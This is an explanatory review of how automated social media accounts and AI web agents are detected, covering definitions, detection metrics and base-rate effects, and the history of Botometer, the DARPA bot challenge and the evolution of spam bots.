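# Identifying autonomous AI agents online: what the record of social bot detection shows

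## Bots, AI agents and how a detector is judged

Software produces much of the activity on websites and social media. Programs publish posts, index pages for search engines, fill in forms and buy goods, often through accounts and pages designed for people. The company that runs a platform or website may need to know whether software controls an account or is visiting a site, which software it is, and who is responsible for what it does. A social media company may want to remove a thousand fake supporters of a candidate. A shop may want to admit a customer's automated assistant but keep out a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk. If the company mistakes a person for a machine, that person can lose an account or an order.

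Researchers have studied how to detect automated social media accounts since about 2010. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks online, now raise much the same problem. Research on both relies on terms that authors use in different ways and on a few statistics that readers easily misread.

### Social bots, cyborgs and agents

A *social bot* is a social media account controlled at least in part by algorithms that can post and interact with other accounts automatically, according to *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a handbook chapter from the team behind the Botometer detector. This definition doesn't require deceit, so it covers an account that posts earthquake alerts as well as one that poses as a voter.

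Many authors define bots by more than automation. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) compares competing definitions, including one from Larsson and Moe that requires software "programmed to mimic the behaviour of human Internet users" and others that treat bots as adversarial by definition. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) use a definition in which social bots promote ideas or products while passing for ordinary users, so automation is necessary but not sufficient. Grimme and colleagues, in *Social Bots* (2017), use a broader definition that includes bots partly steered by people and is not limited to social media.

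Researchers never agreed on what counts as a bot. Cresci's 2020 review, *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, attributes this partly to the mix of disciplines. Computer scientists tend to define bots by activity levels and degree of automation, while social scientists care about the political or social effects of using them. Two researchers can therefore agree on all the facts about an account and still disagree about whether it is a bot.

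A *cyborg* is an account run partly by software and partly by a person. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or how much human intervention makes a bot one. They give two examples that are hard to classify. The first is a news organisation such as the BBC, whose accounts post automatically with occasional human oversight, although journalists write the headlines and readers know the source. The second is a person who schedules posts with a tool such as Tweetdeck. If she writes ten posts on Sunday evening and the tool publishes one every morning at nine, the timing is automated even though she wrote every word. A detector that looks at timing and one that looks at text could therefore classify her account in opposite ways, each with some justification.

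An *AI agent* is software in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with tools, and uses the results to choose the next ones. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) gives the example of a flight from Montreal to Boston, for which a language model alone may suggest options, whereas an agent can book the flight and have the details sent to the user. A *web agent* is an agent that acts on websites through a browser.

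The definition of an AI agent is also unsettled. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, call existing definitions "nebulous" and decline to choose among them. For the Index, they require autonomy, complex goals, direct action on the environment, and enough generality to handle new and loosely specified tasks. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on office computers, require only that the software reach a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools to act with. A home-made script of a few dozen lines that does a single job can meet this definition but fail the Index's generality requirement. For a website, the looser definition is probably more useful, because a narrow agent can fill in a form just as well as a general one.

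When a person and an AI agent share a visit to a website, the question of whether the visitor is human has no single answer. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page for an agent in the Chrome browser, lists restaurant reservations among the agent's uses. The agent can work in the customer's browser, on sites where the customer has already signed in. The customer can take over at any point and hand the task back, and the agent may ask the customer to take over at certain steps, such as a payment. The restaurant's website then receives one visit, from one computer and under one person's account, in which software made some of the clicks and a person made the rest. The customer here is the *user*, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts, and Google is the *operator*, the company or person that runs the agent software.

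### Detection, attribution, authentication and accountability

People often speak of "identifying" a bot or an agent as if that were one job. It covers at least four.

*Detection* means inferring from outside evidence that an account or visitor is automated. *Attribution* means inferring which software or operator is behind it. *Authentication* means checking proof of identity that the visitor supplies. *Accountability* means establishing which person or organisation is responsible for what the account or visitor does. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the next.

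Filling in a web form faster than anyone can type is good evidence that a visitor is automated, but it doesn't identify the program, because many programs do it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding whether a visitor is a bot from the harder task of attributing the visit to a particular agent. The paper combines several kinds of evidence because different applications can share the same network traits.

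Canale and Soulis give a more general reason for caution. They call two programs *behavioural twins* when a detector can observe no difference in their behaviour, although one is an agent and the other an ordinary script. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script. Canale and Soulis admit that this argument is close to a tautology, and it leaves room for detectors that pick up subtler differences, such as the rhythm in which a language model produces its output. They propose checking which remote service a program contacts. Software installed on an office computer can often do this, but a website usually cannot, because the exchange between an agent and its model does not pass through the site.

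Even successful attribution is an inference from traces that somebody can fake. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that careful operators of political bots can spoof network addresses and other indicators, so tying an account to a particular actor is harder than finding that it is a bot. Authentication removes some of this uncertainty. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft technical standard, describes how an automated program can cryptographically sign each request so that the receiving server can verify who sent it.

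A signature helps only with visitors that choose to sign. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, explains that some would sign because bots and websites both want protection against impersonation. An early draft of the charter excluded techniques for distinguishing bots that do not take part from visitors that are not bots. An unsigned request may come from a person or from a bot whose operator prefers to stay anonymous. Authentication therefore does not help a website detect the bots it has most reason to worry about.

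The same early draft excluded authentication of the end user, which leaves a gap between authenticating an agent and holding someone accountable for its actions. A valid signature might show the restaurant that Google's software made the booking. It would not show who the diner is, whether the diner agreed to pay a deposit, or who bears the loss if the agent booked for forty people instead of four. Google tells its users that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including mistakes and unexpected purchases, but the restaurant still has to find the user.

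In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) likewise separate the questions of how to identify an agent, how to authenticate it, how to establish what it may do, and how to keep records that tie its actions to a human authorisation and that nobody can later disown. Their project starts with agents inside companies and leaves for later those from untrusted outside sources, which are the kind a public website mostly faces. Proposals for an *agent ID* aim to fill the same gap with an identifier that links an agent to information such as who is responsible for it.

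A platform that has verified who owns an account can also hold the owner to its rules without detecting whether software wrote the posts.

### What a detector learns from

A detector uses *features*, which are measured properties of an account or a visit. For a social media account, these might be its posts per day, its age, or its ratio of followers to accounts followed. For a website visitor, Kang and colleagues use the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection between browser and server, the headers that describe the browser, the timing of requests, and mouse and keyboard events. A *fingerprint* is a set of technical traits that a site uses to recognise the visiting software.

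Researchers usually build a detector by collecting examples already labelled "bot" or "human" and using an algorithm to find the combinations of features that best separate the two groups. The detector normally gives each account a score, and somebody must choose the threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Botometer's early scores gave the share of its decision trees (small sets of yes-or-no rules) that classified an account as a bot, but Yang and colleagues report that people commonly took these scores for probabilities. When 80% of the trees classify an account as a bot, that does not necessarily mean that 80% of the accounts with that score are bots.

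Researchers call the labels they take as correct the *ground truth*, though a label is often one person's opinion of another person's account. As Gorwa and Guilbeault observe, researchers can never be completely certain that an account is a bot, and people are not especially good at telling. The unsettled definitions make this worse, because labellers with different ideas of a bot produce different labels, and a yes-or-no label does not suit a cyborg. A reported accuracy of 95% therefore means that the detector agreed with the labellers 95% of the time.

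Researchers can avoid this problem with AI agents by running known agents on a test site, as Kang and colleagues did, so they can be sure which agent made each visit. The labels are then sound, but they cover only the agents and tasks that the researchers thought to include.

### Recall, precision and F1

Once the labels are in place, a detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a bot or pass a person, both correct. It can miss a bot, or it can flag a person, which is a *false positive*. (Where the targets are agents, any non-agent that the detector flags as an agent is a false positive, ordinary scripts included.) The common measures are ratios of these counts:

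- *Recall* is the share of real bots that the detector flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people that it flags.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots.
- *F1* combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays low if either of them is low.
- *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. With two classes, that means working out F1 once for bots and once for people. With six kinds of agent it means six scores, and a rare agent counts as much as a common one.

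Recall is the share of bots that a detector flags, and a platform needs it to know how many bots the detector misses. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are actually bots, matters more to a person whose account the platform has just suspended.

### Why the base rate matters

The *base rate* is the share of all accounts or visitors that are real targets. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 45,000 of the 50,000 bots. It would also flag 47,500 of the 950,000 people. Of the 92,500 flagged accounts, about 49% would be bots, and this share is the detector's precision.

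Now let the bots make up 1% of accounts and leave the detector alone. It flags 9,000 bots and 49,500 people, and precision falls to about 15%. In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| Base rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision | F1 for bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 48.6% | 0.63 |
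| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 0.03 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show the collapse. It is 92.5% in the top row and about 95% in the other three. At a base rate of 1%, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99%. Macro-F1 also obscures some of the collapse. At a base rate of 5%, the F1 for people is 0.97, which lifts the average of the two classes to a respectable 0.80.

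Another popular summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does not depend on the base rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person. Recall is calculated only among bots and the false positive rate only among people, so the mix of the two groups has no effect. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing that ROC summaries differ in this way from summaries based on precision. AUC is a fair way to compare two detectors on the same accounts, but it does not measure how many flagged accounts belong to people.

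Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a useful system for detecting network intruders needs a low false positive rate as well as high recall, and states that it is still unclear how low that rate must be. The formula gives the required rate for any particular case. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its current rate.

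Test data can hide all this. Researchers often assemble roughly equal numbers of bots and people, as in the top row of the table, but conditions on the platform that adopts the detector may be those in the third row. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test set contains too many of the rare cases.

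Counting flagged accounts is also a poor way to estimate how many bots there are. In the 5% example the detector flags 9.25% of all accounts, and on a platform with no bots it would still flag 5%. Gallwitz and Kreil call the method circular. The best possible classifier flags an account only when the evidence for "bot", weighted by the base rate, outweighs the evidence for "human", so it needs the base rate as an input. Changing the threshold amounts to assuming a different base rate, and a researcher can get almost any number of bots that way.

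In principle, the true base rate can be calculated from the share of accounts flagged. If *s* is that share, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the base rate is (*s* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*), which recovers the 5% in the example. But this works only if recall and the false positive rate have been measured on accounts like the ones in question, which requires trustworthy labels.

Since base rates are seldom known, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) proposes reporting precision across a plausible range of them. It also says the acceptable precision depends on what happens after a flag. A callback before a large money transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. Similarly, a platform can accept more false alarms if it asks flagged accounts to pass a second check instead of suspending them. In the 5% example, if the second check had the same error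 rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 40,500 bots and 2,375 people would remain flagged. Precision would be about 94%, but recall would drop to 81%. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because someone like the woman whose posts go out every morning at nine will probably fail any second check that also looks at timing.

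## 2010–2017: the first detectors and the features they used

Nearly all the early research on bot detection concerned Twitter, because outsiders could easily collect its data. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* dates the first paper on the subject to January 2010. Most later work assumed that bots and people are clearly separable, and that every bot has individual traits that distinguish it from a legitimate account. If that is true, a detector can judge each account on its own.

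*The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes early bots that mainly posted automatically and could be found by checking for high posting volume. But that check could fail. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) found that bots had posted fewer tweets over their lifetimes than people had. The bots posted faster while active, but many then went silent for long periods or lost their accounts. Cyborgs had posted the most, since many were company accounts that combined an automatic news feed with an employee who answered customers. Chu and colleagues therefore combined posting behaviour with the text of the tweets and the properties of the account.

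### Where the labels came from

Chu and colleagues labelled accounts by hand, reading 60 or more tweets from each and following the links. They labelled an account human if they found original, intelligent and specific content. For example, a person asked about the iPad might praise its large touch screen, while a bot might reply only "I like it". They treated duplicate tweets, spam links and mass following as signs of a bot. They labelled 6,000 accounts in total, split equally among humans, bots and cyborgs. They discarded accounts they found too hard to classify, so their test set left out the cases on which a detector would most likely fail.

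Other researchers used decoy accounts, known as honeypots, to attract spammers. Lee, Caverlee and Webb tried them on MySpace and Twitter in *Uncovering Social Spammers*. In a larger study, *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 decoys on Twitter for seven months. The decoys posted random messages that gave people no reason to follow them, so any account that did was suspect. They attracted about 36,000 accounts. Of the 23,869 that the researchers kept for analysis, Twitter eventually suspended 23%, on average 18 days after a decoy had detected them. The researchers grouped the rest by behaviour and inspected the groups. They found some accounts that repeated the same advertisement and others that behaved politely to gain followers before starting to spam.

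Lee and colleagues called these accounts "content polluters" because of what they spread, whether or not software ran them. Later detectors used them as examples of bots. For legitimate users, Lee's team took about 19,000 randomly chosen accounts that Twitter had not suspended after three months. This was weak evidence that the accounts were legitimate, since Twitter had also not suspended three-quarters of the accounts the decoys caught.

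Researchers could also buy their bots. For *Fame for sale* (2015), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues ordered 3,000 fake followers from three websites in April 2013, at $13 to $19 per thousand. Two sellers delivered more than promised, and Twitter suspended 155 of the third seller's accounts almost at once, which left 3,351. To find human accounts, the researchers invited people to follow an account called @TheFakeProject and sent each follower a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Of 574 followers, 469 solved it. Two sociologists then spent about two months checking another 1,481 Italian accounts by hand. These labels are more trustworthy than a stranger's impression of a profile, but the fake accounts represent only what those three websites were selling.

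### From an account to a score

The best-known detector of the period was BotOrNot, which researchers at Indiana University opened to the public in May 2014 and later renamed Botometer. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) reported over a million requests in less than two years. By 2022 the total had passed half a billion, according to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial for social scientists (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022).

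BotOrNot's makers started with two sets of labelled accounts, about 15,000 that Lee and colleagues had caught with decoys and 16,000 legitimate ones. For each account, they collected up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets by others that mentioned it.

The first detectors converted account data into features. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) lists 1,150 features, and later versions of the detector used more than 1,200. Many of them summarise the same measurement. The time between consecutive tweets, for example, yields eight features: the minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) and entropy (how unpredictable it is). Many features overlap so much that the best ten alone gave an AUC of 0.9.

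The third step was to train a *random forest*, a set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. A tree splits the accounts with a question, such as whether an account is less than 60 days old, and then splits each group with another question. The algorithm selects questions that leave the groups less mixed. Varol and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group with a share *p* of bots. A group of 50 bots and 50 people has an index of 0.5. If a question divides it into one group of 40 bots and 10 people and another of 10 bots and 40 people, the index in each falls to 0.32.

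A visitor checked an account by typing in its name. The service fetched the account's recent tweets and mentions, computed the features, and ran them through the forest to get a score between 0 and 1. Davis and colleagues trained seven forests, one on all the features and one on each of six families, so the visitor could also see which kind of evidence had raised the score. One account in their illustration got 81% for its profile but 40% for its network.

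Finally, anyone who wanted to classify an account as a bot or a person had to choose a threshold score. In the data of Varol and colleagues, people's scores clustered around 0.1 and those of the decoy-caught bots around 0.9, but newer bots that volunteers had labelled by hand clustered around 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would catch many of the newer bots, but 0.8 would miss most of them. Varol and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled accounts. Many users of the tool simply took the midpoint, 0.5, as *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (2018) did in its study of Twitter. Gallwitz and Kreil later disputed what that threshold caught.

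Botometer's developers measured its performance by *cross-validation*. They divided the labelled accounts into equal parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the rest. The first model reached an AUC of 0.95, but Davis and colleagues warned that this probably overstated its current performance because the training accounts were old. Varol and colleagues confirmed this when they tried the model on newer accounts and the AUC fell to 0.85. Training on the old and new accounts together raised it to 0.94.

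### What the features measured

Profile features include the age of an account, the length of its name, the number of digits in its handle, and whether it still has the default picture. Someone who registers thousands of accounts has little reason to choose a photograph for each. Ferrara and colleagues report that bots tended to have newer accounts and longer user names than people. Profile features are easy to collect and interpret, and they gave the best results of any family of features used alone, with an AUC above 0.9.

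Network features describe how an account fits into the activity around it. Botometer mapped who retweeted whom, who mentioned whom, and which hashtags appeared together, then measured properties of each network, such as how densely its points were connected. Its related "friends" features summarised the accounts at the other end of these links, including their ages, languages and numbers of followers. Bots with a common operator often retweet one another, but few people have reason to mention them. These features are less reliable because people do connect with bots. Ferrara and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which over 20% of legitimate users accepted friend requests indiscriminately, and over 60% accepted them from accounts with which they shared at least one contact.

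Botometer's content features counted words, measured how varied they were, and calculated the proportions of verbs, nouns, adjectives and other parts of speech, without judging what an account was saying. A program that fills in a template will repeat the same words and sentence structures. Varol and colleagues also cite research in which deceptive messages tended to use informal language and short sentences. Content features did nearly as well as profile features, but they were designed for English, and people who tweeted in several languages tended to get high bot scores. The public version therefore offered a second score that did not depend on language.

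To measure sentiment, Botometer used dictionaries that rate words for qualities such as happiness and excitement, and it counted emoticons. The case for these features was less direct. Varol and colleagues note that emotional tone affects how information spreads, so someone running a campaign has a reason to control it, but many people who don't use automation are also consistently cheerful or angry. Comparing an account's sentiment with that of its contacts, or following it over time, seems more informative, and teams in the DARPA challenge described below did both.

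Timing features assume that programs act more regularly than people. Chu and colleagues measured regularity by the entropy of the intervals between tweets. If an account always waits exactly one hour, the entropy is zero, because the next interval is certain. If it uses eight different intervals equally often, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A very long session without a break is another sign of a program, since people sleep. Programmers can easily remove both signs, however. They can add random delays in a line or two of code, and Ferrara and colleagues were already describing bots that imitated the daily rhythm of human activity.

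Researchers hoped that a bot that disguised itself in one respect would still reveal itself in another. But Ferrara and colleagues wrote that detecting cyborgs, accounts with a mixture of human and bot features, was "currently impossible for feature-based systems".

### Nineteen features for fake followers

Cresci and colleagues needed far fewer features because they had a much narrower target, fake followers. These accounts exist to raise someone's follower count and don't have to hold a conversation or even post. In a dataset of 1,950 people and 1,950 fakes, the people followed about 466 accounts on average and the fakes about 451. But the people averaged about 916 followers and 1,350 tweets, while the fakes averaged about 18 followers and 61 tweets.

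The most useful of the easily computed features exploited this difference by dividing the number of accounts followed by the square of the number of followers. The result is about 0.0006 for an account with the average human figures and about 1.4 for one with the average fake figures. The 19 features also included the account's age, its number of tweets, and whether the profile had a name, a picture or a web address.

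All 19 features came from the profile because profiles were the fastest data to collect. Twitter limited how often outsiders could request data. One request returned 100 profiles, but reading an account's tweets took at least one request per account, and listing everyone it followed and everyone who followed it took at least two. At the limits Cresci and colleagues report, checking the profiles of a politician's 100,000 followers would take about an hour and a half, fetching their tweets nearly six days, and fetching their connections about 139 days.

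In cross-validation, a random forest classified 98.7% of accounts correctly using only the 19 easily collected profile features, compared with 99.4% using all 49 features that the researchers considered. Bloggers' rules of thumb did much worse. A 22-rule scoring system that a consultant had applied to the followers of Barack Obama and Mitt Romney found only 6% of the purchased fakes. These fakes hardly ever tweeted through Twitter's programming interface, while genuine users often did, which is the opposite of what one blogger's advice assumed.

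Cresci and colleagues then tested the lightweight detector on purchased fake accounts it had not seen, mixed with new accounts they presumed to be human. Accuracy was 97.5% when the presumed humans were a random sample of Twitter accounts and 92.9% when they were followers of Obama. Other algorithms did worse. Logistic regression, which had scored 97% in cross-validation, fell to 55% on the random sample. The detector's lower accuracy on Obama's followers is hard to interpret, because the researchers labelled all of them human based on Twitter's statement that under 5% of its active accounts were false or spam. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that this figure cannot be applied to the followers of a single account, so some of the "people" the detector flagged may well have been fakes.

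In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci contrasts this detector with Botometer, which was designed to recognise bots of every kind and was less accurate as a result.

### The DARPA challenge of 2015

*The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-week contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, held in early 2015. Six teams received the profiles, tweets and changing connections of 7,038 accounts from an earlier competition, in which other teams had run bots on Twitter to counter anti-vaccine activists. The contestants had to find the bots that promoted vaccination, without knowing that there were 39, and separate them from people, bots that tweeted about other subjects, and bots that opposed vaccination. The organisers had records of who had run each bot, so the labels did not depend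 on anyone's impression.

Teams earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also earned a point for each day left in the contest.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University, with Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
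| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | 0 | 24 |

These results are remarkable given that only about 0.55% of the accounts were bots. Varol and colleagues later reported that Botometer wrongly flagged 15% of human accounts and missed 11% of bots. A detector with those error rates would have flagged about 35 of the 39 bots, along with some 1,050 other accounts, and submitting all of them would have scored about minus 228. A team could have done better by submitting only the accounts that the detector scored highest, but no team relied on a ready-made classifier. The Indiana team, which included several of Botometer's makers, used 98 features chosen for the contest.

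The three leading teams all found that machine learning was not enough by itself, because they had too few examples of this kind of bot. Analysts found the first ones by looking for stock photographs, oddly constructed sentences, and profiles that made no sense, such as a picture of a bearded older man on an account named MaryJones17 that mostly discussed college. Sentimetrix, the company that won, found four bots by inspecting suspicious accounts. It then looked for accounts that behaved like those four or were connected to them, on the theory that one program had probably generated many bots, and found 25 more. Those 29 examples were enough to train a classifier, which identified the last ten. Throughout, analysts used a dashboard to sort accounts by suspicious traits, inspect them, and correct the labels that the software learned from.

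The teams also learned immediately from the contest server whether each guess was right, so even a wrong guess, which lost them a quarter of a point, gave them a new labelled example. The Indiana team had several classifiers score every account and adjusted each classifier's influence after each guess. Platforms seldom get such feedback. A company that suspends an account may never learn whether it was correct, and its mistakes harm other people more seriously than a lost quarter-point harmed a team.

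### How many accounts were bots?

Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. They monitored a stream of about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015, and selected some 14 million accounts with English-language profiles, at least 200 tweets in total, and at least 90 during those three months. The sample therefore excluded people who mainly read Twitter, as well as accounts with profiles in other languages.

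The researchers scored these accounts with the model trained on decoy data, then drew 300 from each tenth of the score range to label by hand. Four volunteers helped label them, with examples to consult but no precise rules, and spent about half a minute on each account. Pairs of labellers agreed 75% of the time, compared with the roughly 58% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.41.

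The two ends of the estimate came from different training data. A model trained only on the hand-labelled accounts estimated that up to 15% of accounts were bots. A model trained only on the older decoy data was less sensitive to newer bots and gave 9%. Models trained on mixtures of the two gave figures in between. The range is therefore not a statistical margin of error that probably contains the true figure.

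Each model also needed its own threshold, and a lower threshold classifies more accounts as bots. Varol and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised accuracy on labelled accounts, but bots made up much more than 15% of those samples, and nearly half of the decoy data. A threshold suited to such a sample is generally too low where bots are scarcer, so this choice probably raised the estimate.

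The errors were large compared with the quantity being estimated. The 15% false positive rate would by itself produce the upper figure. The rate across all 14 million accounts was probably lower, because the hand-labelled sample deliberately included many accounts with middling and high scores. But even after the researchers weighted the results to match the full population, the decoy-trained model disagreed with the labellers on 14% of accounts. The total could still be about right if the number of missed bots roughly equalled the number of people wrongly flagged, but the method did not ensure this.

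Varol and colleagues thought even 15% might be too low, since sophisticated bots could have fooled the labellers too. Twitter estimated 5% to 8.5% in a 2014 filing to US regulators. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of such studies, puts most estimates between 9% and 21%. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies count different things, including spam accounts, trolls and bots, and because Ferrara was an author of several of them. Varol and colleagues also did not know how common cyborgs were, or whether to count them as bots.

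## 2011–2020: bots adapt and detectors turn to groups of accounts

Anyone who runs bots can read the research on detecting them and change the traits that a detector measures. In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci calls the result bot evolution and divides it into three waves. First-wave bots, typical until about 2011, had few followers, few posts and obvious signs of automation. Second-wave bots had many more connections and no longer repeated the same message. Third-wave bots, which Cresci dates from 2016, resembled real users more than they resembled earlier bots.

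### How spammers escaped the early detectors

The main study of the second wave is *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers* by Chao Yang (not the Yang from the Botometer team), Harkreader and Gu (2013). The researchers collected nearly 500,000 Twitter accounts and searched their tweets for links to harmful websites. They checked the links against a Google blacklist and opened them in a browser on a virtual machine to see whether the sites altered files or settings. In 2,933 accounts, more than a tenth of the tweets contained harmful links. The researchers read those accounts' tweets and confirmed 2,060 of the accounts as spammers, a label that did not depend on whether software ran the account.

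Four earlier detectors missed about 25% to 40% of these spammers. Some had bought followers, exchanged them with other users, or created fake accounts to follow their own. They also mixed harmless tweets in with the spam, and tools such as Spinbot could reword one message in hundreds of ways.

Chao Yang and colleagues therefore worked out how expensive each feature was to evade. They defined a feature's robustness as the cost of evading it minus the profit that the spammer makes by doing so. Take a detector that flags any account following more than *T* times as many accounts as follow it. A spammer who wants to follow *N* accounts needs *N*/*T* followers to stay under the limit. If each follower costs *c* and each account followed brings in a profit of *p*, the robustness is

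*R* = (*N*/*T*)*c* − *Np*

*R* was low because followers were cheap. Twitter let an account follow more than 2,000 others only if it had enough followers itself, and the researchers calculated that a spammer could get round this rule for $50.

Other features cost more to evade. One compared the number of accounts that a suspect followed with the median number of followers those accounts had. A spammer could have raised the mean by following a few celebrities, but to raise the median it would have to choose popular accounts for about half of those it followed, which would cut its profits sharply. The researchers rated only four of 24 features as highly robust.

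Their best classifier caught about 85% of the spammers, with a false positive rate of about 0.4%. In a trial on 3,500 random, unlabelled accounts, it flagged 70, of which the researchers judged 37 to be posting spam and 25 to be suspicious advertisers. They counted all 62 as correct, for a precision of 89%, although they had said earlier that they did not necessarily treat advertisers as spammers unless the advertisers posted malicious content. If the advertisers are counted as errors, precision falls to 53%.

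### Bots that looked like people

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes three groups of third-wave bots. The first promoted a runner-up in the election for mayor of Rome, who had hired a social media marketing firm. Its almost 1,000 accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, but whenever the candidate posted a tweet, they all retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of people tried to talk to them and never got a reply. The second group advertised a mobile app called Talnts, and the third advertised products on Amazon. Both hid the advertising among harmless tweets.

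The researchers rebuilt Chao Yang's classifier, trained it on its original data, and tested it on roughly equal numbers of bots and people. It flagged 17% of the Rome bots and 14% of the people, which is hardly better than chance. It did somewhat better on the Amazon bots, flagging 41% of them and 15% of the people. Botometer flagged only 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of the Amazon bots.

Cresci treats the classifier's failure as evidence that bots had evolved past it. A simpler explanation may also be true. The classifier had learned from spammers who posted links to harmful websites, while the newer bots promoted a politician and ordinary products. A detector trained on one kind of bot may fail on another even if nobody has tried to evade it. The Amazon accounts dated on average from 2011, the year Chao Yang's team published the first version of its work, so at least some of them probably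 weren't a response to that work.

### What people and Twitter missed

In the same study, Cresci and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the newer bots. They recruited Twitter users through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid jobs, and offered them ten cents for every five accounts they classified as "spambot" or "genuine". Contributors had to answer more than 70% of a set of easy test questions correctly, and each could judge at most 100 accounts. 247 people from 42 countries judged 4,428 accounts. At least three people judged each account, and the majority determined its classification.

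They recognised 91% of the older bots (1,385 of 1,516) and 92% of the genuine accounts (1,267 of 1,377), but only 24% of the newer bots (328 of 1,393). Tossing a coin would have caught about half of the newer bots, so people must have mistaken the profiles for real users.

The 91% is probably a little too high, because the test questions included older bots from Chao Yang's data, and contributors who were bad at spotting such accounts were likely to fail the test and be excluded from the results. Contributors also judged accounts one at a time, whereas the researchers had found the newer bots by comparing many accounts' timelines side by side.

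Cresci and colleagues also left several groups of accounts alone for years and then checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

| Group | Type | Accounts | Average year of creation | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers from Chao Yang's data | Older | 1,000 | 2009 | 8.6% |
| Spammers posting scam links | Older | 100 | 2014 | 99.0% |
| Purchased fake followers | Older | 3,351 | 2012 | 73.5% |
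| Retweeters of the Rome candidate | Newer | 994 | 2012 | 4.6% |
| Promoters of the Talnts app | Newer | 3,457 | 2014 | 3.8% |
| Advertisers of Amazon products | Newer | 467 | 2011 | 0.0% |

In his review, Cresci summarises these results as platforms removing 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones. However, all the data came from Twitter, and adding up the groups gives removal rates of 59% and just under 4%. Purchased fake followers make up three-quarters of the older bots, so they largely determine the 60% figure. The spammers from Chao Yang's data survived nearly as well as the Rome bots. The dates in the table show that "older" and "newer" refer to a bot's design, not its age.

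### Why detectors turned to groups

If a bot is convincing enough, it can't be identified from its account alone. A thousand such bots are easier to detect because the same person runs them for the same purpose. If hundreds of apparently unconnected accounts retweet a politician within minutes every time he tweets, the pattern is suspicious even though each retweet looks normal.

From about 2012, several teams independently built detectors on this idea. Groups provided more data than single accounts. Many of the new methods were also *unsupervised*, meaning they looked for clusters of similar accounts without first learning from labelled examples, so they could find a kind of bot that nobody had labelled yet.

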